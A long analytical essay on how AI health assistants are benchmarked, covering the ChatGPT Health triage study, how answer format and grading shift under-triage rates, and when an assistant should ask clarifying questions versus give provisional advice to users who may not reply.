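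Evidence from newer models is mixed. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested models for undesirable conduct, such as flattery, in first replies and in longer conversations. The two rankings of 15 models had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on opening requests (74.7%) and on second follow-ups (68.6%). Part of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge couldn't see the evidence the model had gathered earlier. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found something like a trade-off among systems that look up documents before answering. The method that worked best in a single turn lost the most points when the question was split across several messages.

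A fuller first answer may therefore cause some problems later in the conversation, but nobody has shown that it must. These problems may also become smaller, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to handle facts that arrive over several turns. They would affect only people who continue the conversation.

The first-question scores in the Reddit data also come closest, among these benchmarks, to grading single-shot advice, because real patients wrote the messages, with whatever omissions they made. But Munnangi and Savage discarded every conversation with fewer than two follow-up questions, so everyone who asked once and left is missing. The physicians' first replies may also be a poor standard for such people, since a physician who expects the patient to write again can save some advice for later.

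### Noticing what is missing

An assistant can't ask about a missing fact, or allow for it in its advice, unless it notices the fact is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested this with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the researchers knew how many facts were missing and which ones would settle the answer.

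In the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing but were much worse at judging how much. When a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked out exactly the right facts in more than 40% of these problems. During conversations, they often stopped asking questions before they had enough information.

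In this test, when a model's first question missed the relevant facts but its second found them, the model was usually about as likely to gather enough information as when its first question was good. This result depends on every question getting a reply. If a user leaves after a bad first question, the model can't ask a better one.

Huang and colleagues score whether a model gathered enough facts separately from whether its answer was right, because a model can guess the right answer without those facts. In MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, one mid-sized model got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right using only the incomplete opening information. Huang and colleagues see this as a flaw in the benchmark, since it hides whether the model can ask good questions. But someone who sends one message can only get an answer based on incomplete information, so for them this score is more relevant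 than the score after a full interview. It may still make the model look safer than it is, because a model that always chose the most likely explanation would usually be right but would miss the rare emergencies.

Advice can also require fewer facts than a diagnosis does. If the person with diabetes can't keep fluids down, a model that kept asking questions until only one diagnosis remained would ask for a meter reading that the person can't provide, even though the advice doesn't depend on it.

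### A test in which users leave

Some researchers have built simulated users who don't fully cooperate. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes users who are vague, contradict themselves or refuse to answer. But even a refusal is a reply, which gives the assistant another turn to offer advice. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), which tests whether models follow instructions, the conversation ends after the model fails several times in a row. The simulated patients in *SIM-UT* could leave early, but they mainly did so when they were satisfied with the answer.

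In the closest design, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users with different amounts of patience, without telling it how many questions each user would answer (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*). However, the task was to generate an image, so when the user stops answering, the assistant can still produce one from what it has learned so far, whereas a person who has closed a medical chat gets nothing more.

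No published benchmark seems to grade the advice users have received by the time they leave. A suitable test could combine parts of existing benchmarks.

The designer would start with cases where experts agree on what the person should do, and open each with an incomplete message, preferably one written by a real user. Several cases should share the same opening, as in the problems Huang and colleagues built. For example, three people with type 1 diabetes might all write that they have been vomiting since morning. One has ketoacidosis, one has dangerously low blood sugar after taking the usual insulin, and one has a mild stomach bug and is keeping fluids down. Advice to rest and sip water would suit only the third. If the test contained only that case, a model could get full marks for advice that would be dangerous for the other two.

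Simulated users would answer the assistant's questions, and a script would make a set share of them leave after each turn. The assistant wouldn't know who was about to leave. The grader would read only what the assistant had written before the user left and decide whether the user had received the right advice.

Testers could let every conversation run to the end, cut the transcript after each reply and grade each shortened version. A user's departure can't change what the assistant has already written, so one conversation provides a score for each point where the user might leave. Testers could also regrade old transcripts this way, unless the assistant was told to hold back its advice, as in MedRoundsQA.

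This example uses invented scores to compare two assistants. One asks questions first and advises later, while the other advises at once and then refines its advice. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the user has received the right advice by that point in the conversation. The shares of users come from the lengths of real health conversations in HealthChat-11K.

| User leaves after | Share of users | Asks first | Advises first |
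|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 55% | 10 | 60 |
| Second reply | 18% | 30 | 65 |
| Third reply | 9% | 60 | 70 |
| Fourth reply or later | 18% | 90 | 75 |
| Average over all users | | 32.5 | 64.5 |

A conventional benchmark would report only the scores of 90 and 75, so the assistant that asks first would win. But averaged over all users, that assistant does half as well as the other. If users left only after the first reply, asking first would be better only when fewer than about 23% of them left.

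This calculation assumes that the same share of users leaves each assistant at each point, but the assistant that asks first would probably keep more of its users, because a question gives them a reason to write again and a full answer may not. Testers need studies of real users to learn how people respond to questions. Until they have that data, they would do better to publish a score for each point at which users might leave than a single average. A clinic whose patients nearly always reply and a charity whose callers can't ring back could then each weight the scores by how often their own users leave at each point.

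Bad advice can leave a user worse off than no advice. A confident instruction to stay at home might talk someone out of going to hospital, whereas someone who receives only a question can still rely on their own judgment. The grader should therefore record right advice, no advice and dangerous advice separately.

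## Why does the same case score differently when the answer format changes?

Graders have to decide what a first reply recommends before they can mark it as right or dangerous. Some triage tests avoid this step by making the model choose one letter from a list. Others let the model write freely and have a judge turn the reply into a letter. The two methods can produce very different rates of under-triage on the same cases.

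### Where the 51.6% came from

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* and reported that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies. It also sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

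The test used 60 vignettes in the form of messages from patients. They covered 30 situations, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as blood tests added. Every message told the model to rely only on the information given, explain its answer briefly, state its confidence as a percentage and choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
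- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Even a model that would normally ask clarifying questions had to choose an answer. Each vignette had 16 variants that differed in details such as the patient's race and gender.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the headline figure rests on only four of the 60 vignettes, the ones with D as their single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described early diabetic ketoacidosis. Each had 16 variants, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were too low, including 28 for the asthma vignettes.

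The 51.6% is therefore mostly a finding about one asthma patient, who had used an inhaler four times and could still speak in full sentences. We also learn much less from 64 answers to four lightly edited cases than we would from answers to 64 different emergencies. ChatGPT Health correctly sent patients with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta to the emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but the 51.6% doesn't include those cases.

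OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also said those questions can change the assessment of risk.

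Ramaswamy's team argued in the paper that real users would probably fare no better, because they give less complete information than a clinician's vignette. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will use the tool for triage even though OpenAI says it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable for users who answer follow-up questions, but more than half of the health conversations in HealthChat-11K ended after one turn. The test made the model advise without asking anything, which put it in the same position as an assistant whose user won't reply. Requiring the model to answer with a single letter is less realistic, because ordinary users don't ask for that.

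### Six models, four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. They gave one standard version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had an AI model rewrite each vignette in words a patient might use, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or apparent urgency.

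| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

For the free-text answers, two AI judges each chose the letter that best matched the main recommendation, and the researchers averaged the results. They told the judges to ignore contingency advice, such as what to do if symptoms got worse.

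Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the emergencies varied threefold. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the format hardly mattered, because the four emergencies are too small a share of the test to move its average much.

With the original prompt, all the emergency errors came from the asthma vignette without measurements. All six models recommended the emergency department for both ketoacidosis patients every time. This suggests that ChatGPT Health's errors on ketoacidosis were not typical of leading models, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health itself handles these cases correctly. The researchers couldn't test it because it wasn't available in their region.

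They did look up ChatGPT Health's answers in the data that Ramaswamy's team had released. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their standard versions, or 25%, and they treat this as the fairest figure to compare with their own. But four answers are a very small sample, and these were unusually good. ChatGPT Health chose C for 15 of the 16 variants of the asthma vignette without measurements, and the standard version happened to be the exception. Across all 16 variants, it under-triaged an average of about two of the four emergencies.

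### What the judges counted as a miss

When the models answered the patient-style emergencies in free text, half of the judges' labels were too low, and all of those were Cs. None of the answers told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks.

The answers to the asthma vignette without measurements said the patient should be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or emergency department. For the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements, they typically said to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body burns fat) and be seen that day, but to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them.

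The scale has no level for "today", so a judge has to round advice to seek care today up to "emergency department now" or down to "within 24 to 48 hours". Judges who ignore contingencies will tend to round down.

The judge's effect on the score is clearest with the original wording and free-text answers. Each of the six models gave one answer to the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements. Two judges scored the same six answers: one counted one answer as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five.

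Comparisons between formats are harder to interpret because the models wrote a new answer for each one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recommend something different when it has to pick a letter, and that their design can't separate this from a change in scoring. They are less careful elsewhere, where they write that "identical advice" scores as D when a model gives it as a letter. The two letter formats also differ, since one required an explanation and the other forbade it.

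An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that the recommendation itself can change. The researchers used their own asthma case to test five models and ran each format 25 times. In free text, every model recommended emergency care every time. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. Both Claude models still chose it every time.

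In that experiment the forced letter made the models look more dangerous, and in the 60-vignette study it made them look safer. A developer therefore can't correct for format by adding a fixed number of points to a score. The researchers revised their conclusion after the second study. Their paper was first titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, and the later title includes "not only model capability".

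In a small test with one asthma case and one ketoacidosis case, adding the ban on clarifying questions did not lower any of the four models' scores. Letting the models answer in free text raised GPT-5.2's score from five correct answers out of ten to ten, and Gemini 3 Flash's from six to ten.

General instructions about triage can also change scores. In one test, models were told to reason like an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% on the patient-style cases, compared with 86.7% when it only chose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each model answered each case only once with these instructions, so small differences mean little, but a 15-point drop is hard to dismiss as chance.

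### Opening question or final answer?

Of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages, 60% said that whether the patient needed more urgent care depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that such an answer is the first step in a conversation, and that a single-turn test "scores the opening question as if it were the final answer". In normal use, the patient would report a glucose reading or say whether the inhaler had helped, and the model would revise its advice.

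The researchers' remedy is to write the patient's replies in advance, so the test doesn't need another AI model to improvise them. A question about fever, for example, gets a fixed answer, and graders score the advice at the end. The researchers call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

Scripted user replies would show how well an assistant serves people who answer its questions. But someone who never writes again receives only the assistant's opening question, so it is correct to score that question as the final answer.

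The researchers counted both questions and conditional answers, which also affect a user with only one interaction very differently. A question such as "do you have a fever?" is useless if nobody reads the reply, but a patient can follow "if the tightness returns within four hours, go now" without sending another message. The researchers describe conditional answers as deferring the decision to the patient's next message, yet many of these answers make the decision depend on something the patient can observe alone.

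The 60% is a rough count because the researchers searched for keywords rather than having people read every answer. It also includes answers that made a firm recommendation and then added a warning, so the share that left the main decision open must be smaller.

People writing from home often have only symptoms to report, and the models did worse on such cases. In free text, they were right on 72.6% of the vignettes without measurements and 84.7% of those with them. The researchers object that the ketoacidosis vignette without a glucose reading is unrealistic, because a patient with known type 1 diabetes would normally have one. Most would, but a patient whose meter has broken is among those who most need correct advice without a reading.

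The study has only weak evidence that the free-text advice was safe. One physician, who was also an author, reviewed 24 answers, chosen to include many that the judges disagreed on. The physician rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe. For the 15 most contested answers, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but the physician's own view of the right care matched the answer key for only six.

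Fraile Navarro and colleagues take this as a sign that some apparent model errors are disagreements among doctors about the standard. They may be right, particularly about the asthma patient, whom their physician would not have sent to the emergency department. But three physicians had set the original answers using medical society guidelines, and one physician's dissent is weak evidence that those answers were wrong.

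### Looking inside smaller models

In a follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked whether the format changes how a model understands a case or only how it chooses an answer. They gave the 60 vignettes to three small models whose internal activity researchers can inspect: Gemma 3 in two sizes and Qwen3-8B.

A simple classifier was trained to predict from that activity whether a case was an emergency. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. While the models were reading the case, the classifier scored 0.95 or higher in both formats. Just before the models began to answer, its score was lower, and for Qwen it was close to chance.

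The researchers conclude that the format acts mainly where the model chooses its answer, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. These models process text from left to right, and the instruction to choose a letter came after the case, so their activity while reading the case had to be the same in both formats, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Activity later dropped about as much before free-text answers as before letters, so the drop can't by itself explain why the two formats scored differently. When the researchers altered the internal features they had linked to the format, at most two of the 60 answers changed.

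The smallest model scored 55.0% when it answered with a letter and 71.7% in free text. In 13 of the 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it had chosen B when the correct answer was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of care, its score with letters rose to 69.8%, which suggests that much of its apparent weakness came from the layout of the answer list. The larger Gemma model scored 10 points higher with letters than in free text, and shuffling changed its score little.

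Conditional answers explained hardly any of the gap in these models. The judges found at most four free-text answers per model that didn't commit to one level of care. This may be consistent with the 60% for the larger models, since the judges counted only answers that left the level of care open.

### The same trade-off in 12 models

Four emergency vignettes can't show whether models usually convey less urgency in prose. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats on far more cases, using the same A-to-D scale. Its 914 cases come from five public datasets. They include health conversations with AI, Reddit posts, messages to doctors and clinical vignettes, among them the ones from Ramaswamy's team.

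Emergency physicians labelled 667 of the cases, with five rating each case, and the other 247 kept the labels from their original datasets. The physicians disagreed too much about 217 cases to give them one right answer, and another 170 had two acceptable neighbouring levels. That left 527 clear cases for measuring accuracy.

Twelve models answered each case in two formats, first by choosing a letter and then by replying as they would to a user. GPT-4.1 judged how much urgency each written reply conveyed. The researchers call the second format conversational, but the model wrote only one reply and received no answer, so the test is more relevant to single-shot users than the name suggests. Each model answered five times per format, and the researchers used its most common result.

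The table gives the results for five of the models, with the letter format first and the written reply second.

| Model | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 71.9% | 7.7% → 2.5% | 7.1% → 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% → 76.7% | 18.2% → 6.8% | 2.5% → 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% → 77.2% | 14.2% → 4.9% | 8.5% → 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% → 78.0% | 25.1% → 8.0% | 4.2% → 14.0% |
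| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% → 61.9% | 31.3% → 2.5% | 15.4% → 35.7% |

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in written replies. When a model's two results for a case differed, the written reply conveyed less urgency 91% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats but under-triaged more than twice as often in written replies, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have missed this increase.

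With written replies, Claude Opus 4.7 over-triaged about 27 fewer cases and under-triaged 98 more. (Another table in the paper lists its under-triage rate as 25.0%, which makes little difference here.) Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip, a judgment to be made when choosing the metric.

These percentages are not estimates of how often real users get bad advice, because half of the 527 clear cases are emergencies, a much larger share than in everyday use. A softer reply therefore counts as an error in many more cases.

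Bias in the judge, GPT-4.1, doesn't seem to explain the shift. Two of the researchers labelled 132 replies without seeing GPT-4.1's labels. They agreed with it in 75% and 84% of cases and with each other in 73%, and GPT-4.1 didn't consistently read less urgency into the replies than they did. But all three followed the same rules, which required them to score the main recommendation, so the check shows that people can apply the rules about as consistently as the model can, not what a patient would understand from the replies.

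The models also received different instructions in the two formats. When they chose a letter, the prompt included a direct question about urgency and defined D as needing the resources of an emergency department. When they wrote a reply, the test added a question about urgency to the vignettes and the messages to doctors, but not to the Reddit posts or the conversations with AI. The last two sources supply about four fifths of the clear cases.

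Some of the softer replies may therefore come from models answering a different question, such as what a rash might be. This weakens the claim that a model recognised the urgency and then played it down. It has less effect on estimates of what users receive, because many people with an urgent problem don't ask how urgent it is.

### When the model knows more than it conveys

Linzmayer and colleagues report that replies to emergencies often open with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and later list the reasons to go to an emergency department. If the same model chooses D when asked for a letter, has it failed the user who reads only the reply?

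The letter is imperfect evidence of a model's medical knowledge. If the model's assessment is that a patient should be seen today, it has to choose between "now" (D) and "within 24 to 48 hours", and it may choose D only because that is the safer option. Its written reply could then reflect its assessment more accurately. A milder reply is also often better for patients who don't need emergency care, and written replies to the less urgent cases in AcuityBench were more accurate than letters.

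But the user never sees the letter, and knowledge that doesn't affect the reply can't help them. A single-shot user has only the reply, so a grader should ask whether this person, with what they know and have, could use it to take the right action.

A reply might tell the person with type 1 diabetes and no working meter that this could be ketoacidosis, that they should be seen today, and that they should go to the emergency department if their ketones are high or they can't check them. A judge who scores only the main recommendation would label this reply C. But this person can't check their ketones, so following the reply would take them to the emergency department, provided they read to the end and apply the last condition to themselves.

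If the reply leaves out "or they can't check them", the judge would still label it C. The person then has a test they can't do and an instruction to be seen today, and late in the evening they may decide to call the clinic tomorrow instead. Both versions get the same score, although the one without those words has failed the person and the one with them probably hasn't.

A model can also leave the user to make a decision that it could have made itself. If the user has already written that they can't keep fluids down, "go to the emergency department if you can't keep fluids down" is accurate but needlessly indirect. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to pick out the good suggestions in a chatbot's answer, so a grader should give this reply less credit than a plain instruction to go.

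Comparing the letter with the reply is still useful to a developer. If a model chooses the right letter but writes a reply that is too mild, the developer should work on how the model writes advice. If both are wrong, the model may lack the necessary medical judgment. Judgment and advice can also conflict within one answer. Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health explained the danger of early respiratory failure and then advised the patient to wait.

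None of these studies showed the replies to patients and asked where they would go, although patients' choices could change the results a great deal. In the patient-style free-text format, judges scored half of the emergency replies as under-triage, always for advice at level C. If two thirds of the patients who received those replies went to an emergency department anyway, about 17% of all emergency patients would go without emergency care, which matches the under-triage rate with the original prompt. If none of them went, the figure would be 50%. The Portuguese follow-up of Ada users gives some reason to fear the higher end of this range, since many of them chose less urgent care than they had planned.

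## Should the assistant ask first or answer at once?

In a study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, more than a third of the free-text answers to patient-style messages included a question. The patient's reply might contain the one fact that determines what they should do, but an assistant that asks before it advises risks leaving the patient without advice if they don't reply.

### Working out when to ask

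Suppose an evaluator scores how much a user gains from an exchange. A score of 0 means the user is no better off than if they had never written, and 1 means they got the best advice anyone could have given. A negative score means the exchange left them worse off. Whether to ask then depends on four quantities:

- r, the reply rate
- A, the value of answering now
- B, the value of the answer the assistant gives after the user replies
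- N, the value to a user who leaves with only a question

If the assistant only asks a question, a share r of users reply and get B, and the rest leave with N. The average is r × B + (1 − r) × N. Answering at once gives everyone A. As long as B is larger than N, asking alone is better when

r > (A − N) / (B − N)

With hypothetical values of 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for N, asking without also answering is better only if more than 67% of users reply.

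The assistant can also give a provisional answer and ask its question in the same reply. Suppose the provisional answer is worth 0.55 to someone who doesn't write back. It is worth slightly less than a plain answer would be, because the question takes up space and may lead the user to put off acting.

| Share of users who reply | Question alone | Plain answer | Provisional answer and question |
|---|---|---|---|
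| 0% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 45% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, adding a question to a provisional answer is worthwhile if at least about one user in seven replies. If nobody can reply, as on a voice line where callers can ask only one question, the plain answer is best.

In this table, a question alone never beats a provisional answer with a question, partly because the table uses the same reply rate for both. Users who already have advice to act on may see less reason to reply. If 90% of users would reply to a question alone, about 74% would have to reply to a provisional answer with a question for it to do as well.

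Real values for A, B and N would be hard to measure, and each can mislead an evaluator in its own way.

A depends on how much harm wrong advice does, as well as on how often the assistant is right. Suppose right advice is worth 1 and wrong advice does equal harm, or −1. An assistant that is right 80% of the time then has an A of 0.6. If wrong advice does four times as much harm, A falls to 0, and asking without answering is better if any users reply. If wrong advice does even more harm, a question that nobody answers is still better than the assistant's guess. If the assistant has a safer answer than its best guess, such as sending the person to a pharmacist, the question should be compared with that answer.

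Advice given after the user answers a question is much more valuable than immediate advice only if the missing fact would change it. In the test of investment advice by Bakshi and colleagues, a clarifying question was valuable because it removed most of the difference caused by a mistaken first answer. For the person with type 1 diabetes who can't keep fluids down, a meter reading wouldn't change the advice, so asking for it first isn't justified, however likely the person is to reply. Advice that waits for a reply also loses value with time, because the user may reply after it would have done the most good.

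N is rarely exactly zero. Asking whether chest pain is spreading to the arm may alert someone to the danger even if they never reply. Other questions do harm because the user waits for the conversation to continue or takes a routine-sounding question to mean that nothing is urgent. In the example above, the threshold for asking alone is 57% if N is 0.2 and 73% if N is −0.2.

An average reply rate can also mislead when the users who most need help are the least likely to reply. Suppose half of an assistant's users have minor problems and 80% of them reply, while the other half are seriously ill and only 10% of them feel well enough to reply. The average is 45%, and at that rate the combined reply looks clearly best. But for the seriously ill users, the combined reply is slightly worse than a plain answer, and a question alone is worth only 0.09.

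### Google's experiments with questions

People often say they like being asked questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 US adults discussed their own health questions with chatbots. The paper calls asking the user about missing facts "context-seeking".

Their first study compared two prototypes in hour-long interviews with ten people. One gave possible causes of the person's symptoms straight away and then asked questions. The other had instructions to ask at least four questions before giving any answer. Eight of the ten preferred the one that asked first. Some said it felt more like talking to a doctor, and one said it relieved them of having to work out how much information to give.

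This supports a high value for B, at least as users perceive it. Someone with symptoms often doesn't know which details are relevant, as the incomplete first messages in the Oxford trial also showed. But everyone in the study had agreed to stay for an hour with a researcher watching. Outside a study, asking four questions before answering risks losing the user. If 90% of users answer each question, about 66% remain after four. With the invented values above, asking four questions and then answering would be worth 0.59, slightly less than answering at once.

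One published transcript shows both the benefit and the risk of asking a long series of questions. A man with a condition that raises the number of platelets in the blood began by asking for the normal range. The assistant responded with three questions, including one about medicines, and didn't give the range. He answered about one question per message, and mentioned that he was taking hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count, only in his fifth message, after the assistant had asked about medicines again.

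That was worth knowing, but the assistant then confused the order of two test results and told him that his count appeared to be rising despite the drug. In his next message, he pointed out that it had fallen from 642,000 to 425,000. If he had left before sending that message, he would have gone away with a false warning.

In the final study, 130 people each used two assistants in random order, without being told which was which. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no special instructions. The other was a version that the researchers had trained and prompted to seek context. About 96% of its first replies contained a question, compared with about 10% of the ordinary model's.

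The questioning assistant showed the conversation and its questions in the left column of the screen and the best answer so far in the right, so a person who ignored the questions still had an answer to read. The researchers had also tried hiding the answer behind a button, but all participants preferred it visible, and some had not realised that they could open it. A user who reads one reply and leaves could miss a hidden answer.

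Participants preferred the questioning assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose for a future topic. The last result is a little surprising, given that they found the questioning assistant more helpful. Perhaps answering questions is tiring, or they expected their next question to be simpler.

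The comparison can't show how much of the preference came from the questions because, as Sayres and colleagues acknowledge, the layout also differed, with the ordinary model using a single column. It also can't show whether the questions led to better decisions, because the researchers told participants not to treat the replies as advice or act on them.

The study also doesn't cover people who leave the conversation. The researchers recruited participants to hold two conversations and asked them to spend at least three minutes on each. The results are good evidence that people who stay like being asked questions, and the two-column screen is a sensible way to ask without withholding advice. Text messages and phone calls have no second column, so the assistant would have to give its advice before asking its question.

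### How often do people answer?

In the same studies, the share of participants who answered the assistant's questions varied widely. In the first study, nine of the ten participants answered at least one question from the prototype that gave an immediate answer, and all ten did so with the prototype that made them wait. In the second study, which used a different version of the questioning assistant, only one of ten answered its questions directly.

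In the second study, the assistant's answers were longer, and its questions sometimes appeared in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants skimmed and often missed the questions, or didn't think they needed to respond. One took them as "just questions for me to ask myself". The researchers had also widened the study beyond symptoms to topics such as diet and treatment, where people may have had less to add. Nothing suggests that the participants were less cooperative.

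Ten people are too few to estimate a reply rate precisely. One reply out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, and ten out of ten with a rate as low as about 70%. But the gap between the two studies is too large to be due to chance, and suggests that a question's wording and position can determine whether almost everyone replies or hardly anyone does. A rate measured in one product may therefore be useless for another.

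In the second study, six participants preferred the assistant that asked questions, and three preferred the ordinary one. Some people must therefore have liked an assistant whose questions they never answered. A developer relying on these ratings could conclude that the questions were working when users had provided hardly any information in response.

Reply rates are hard to find for people who use an assistant for their own purposes, with no researcher involved. In HealthChat-11K, 45% of conversations went beyond the first answer. This matches the middle row of the table above, but it isn't a reply rate, because many of those first answers contained no question and people who wrote again may have wanted to ask something new. In Google's second study, participants kept writing, but one who had asked about the best diet for a healthy scalp then asked whether lack of sleep causes vitamin deficiencies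 instead of answering the assistant's questions.

The continuation rate could also be too low. Some people leave after a full answer because they think the conversation is over, but would have replied to a question. In the randomised study, conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the questioning assistant and 3.29 with the ordinary one. On other topics, conversations with the questioning assistant were shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. These averages cover only the conversations that participants chose to upload.

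A company with its own logs could measure the reply rate fairly easily. Sayres and colleagues had an AI model sort each user message into one of 11 types, including supplying information the assistant had asked for and not responding at all. The company could sort what follows each assistant reply that contains a question in the same way, then calculate the share of questions that users answer.

But assistants tend to ask when a message is vague, and people who write vague messages may be unusually likely or unlikely to reply. To measure the effect of asking, the company would have to choose at random whether the assistant only asks a question or also gives a provisional answer. It should test this on low-stakes topics, since it would be hard to justify withholding advice from someone with chest pain to measure a reply rate.

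### Training a model to weigh the cost of a question

Developers can train a model to ask fewer or better questions, but the result depends on how users behave during training. Google's team combined prompting with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good replies, and revised the assistant after each round of interviews. The people interviewed had all agreed to stay, so the process had no obvious way to penalise a question that drives users away or goes unanswered.

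Suppose a developer trains a model with simulated users who always reply, and rewards it based on the final answer. In the table above, a question alone and a provisional answer with a question both score 0.90 when everyone replies, so the reward doesn't favor including early advice. If the developer also rewards brevity, the model will learn to leave the advice out. If the developer instead made 55% of simulated users leave without replying, and scored whatever they had received by then, a question alone would score 0.41 and a provisional answer with a question would score 0.71. The reward would then strongly favor giving advice first.

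The impatient users that Pranav M R and colleagues simulated would be a starting point for training, but training for medical or legal advice would have to stop when the user leaves.

Another approach is to estimate each time how much the missing information would improve the answer, and to ask only if that exceeds the harm done by asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reason this way, but for a user who answers every question. For users who may leave, the improvement has to be multiplied by the probability of getting a reply. In the example, a reply improves a provisional answer by 0.35, and asking makes the first response worse by 0.05. At a 45% reply rate, the expected improvement is about 0.16, so asking is worthwhile. At a 10% reply rate, it is 0.035, which is less than the harm.

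A better question doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse when instructed to ask clarifying questions. A developer should therefore check that B is higher than A before teaching a model to ask more often.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. They should first try to fill gaps from the conversation or trusted outside sources, and ask only if they are still uncertain. A model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Where feasible, it should ask and start work at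 the same time.

That default is close to giving a provisional answer with a question, which does well in the table at most reply rates. In its guidance, OpenAI lists the user's time and the delay as drawbacks of asking, but doesn't mention that the user may never reply, which is often the biggest drawback for someone with only one interaction.

The examples in the document show how much this omission matters:

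| Request | What OpenAI wants | A user who can't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume New York, and invite a correction | Gets a usable list if the guess is right |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about tone and shared memories | Gets no card |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo | Ask for the name of the medicine | Gets no information, but no dangerous guess |

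Under the guidance, a model should not answer the colleges question only by asking which Rochester the user means, and it should not answer the card request with a generic card, because such a card "would not really advance the conversation". That reason is fair if the conversation will continue, but a husband or wife who can send only one message and must write the card by tonight would presumably prefer a bland verse to a question about shared memories.

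The pill is a harder case. Guessing that a blurred label reads ibuprofen could lead someone to take the wrong drug, so A is negative and asking is better than guessing at any reply rate. The assistant could also tell the user not to take the pill until a pharmacist has identified it, which gives a user who can't reply something safe to do.

OpenAI also distinguishes interactive use, where a person chats with the model, from programmatic use, where software processes the output. It encourages clarifying questions "if and only if" the use is interactive. In programmatic use, the model should do the task even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. For example, when a developer asks for Python code to be translated to JavaScript, with nothing but code in the reply, the model shouldn't ask where the code will run. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model assumes one common environment and notes this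 in a code comment.

A person who can send only one message fits neither category, because they can understand advice, unlike software, but can't answer a question. Models should assume interactive use unless something indicates otherwise, so they will treat this person as someone who can reply. The person needs a response more like the translated code, with the task done and the assumption stated where they will see it. The assistant can also turn some questions into conditions that the user checks alone.

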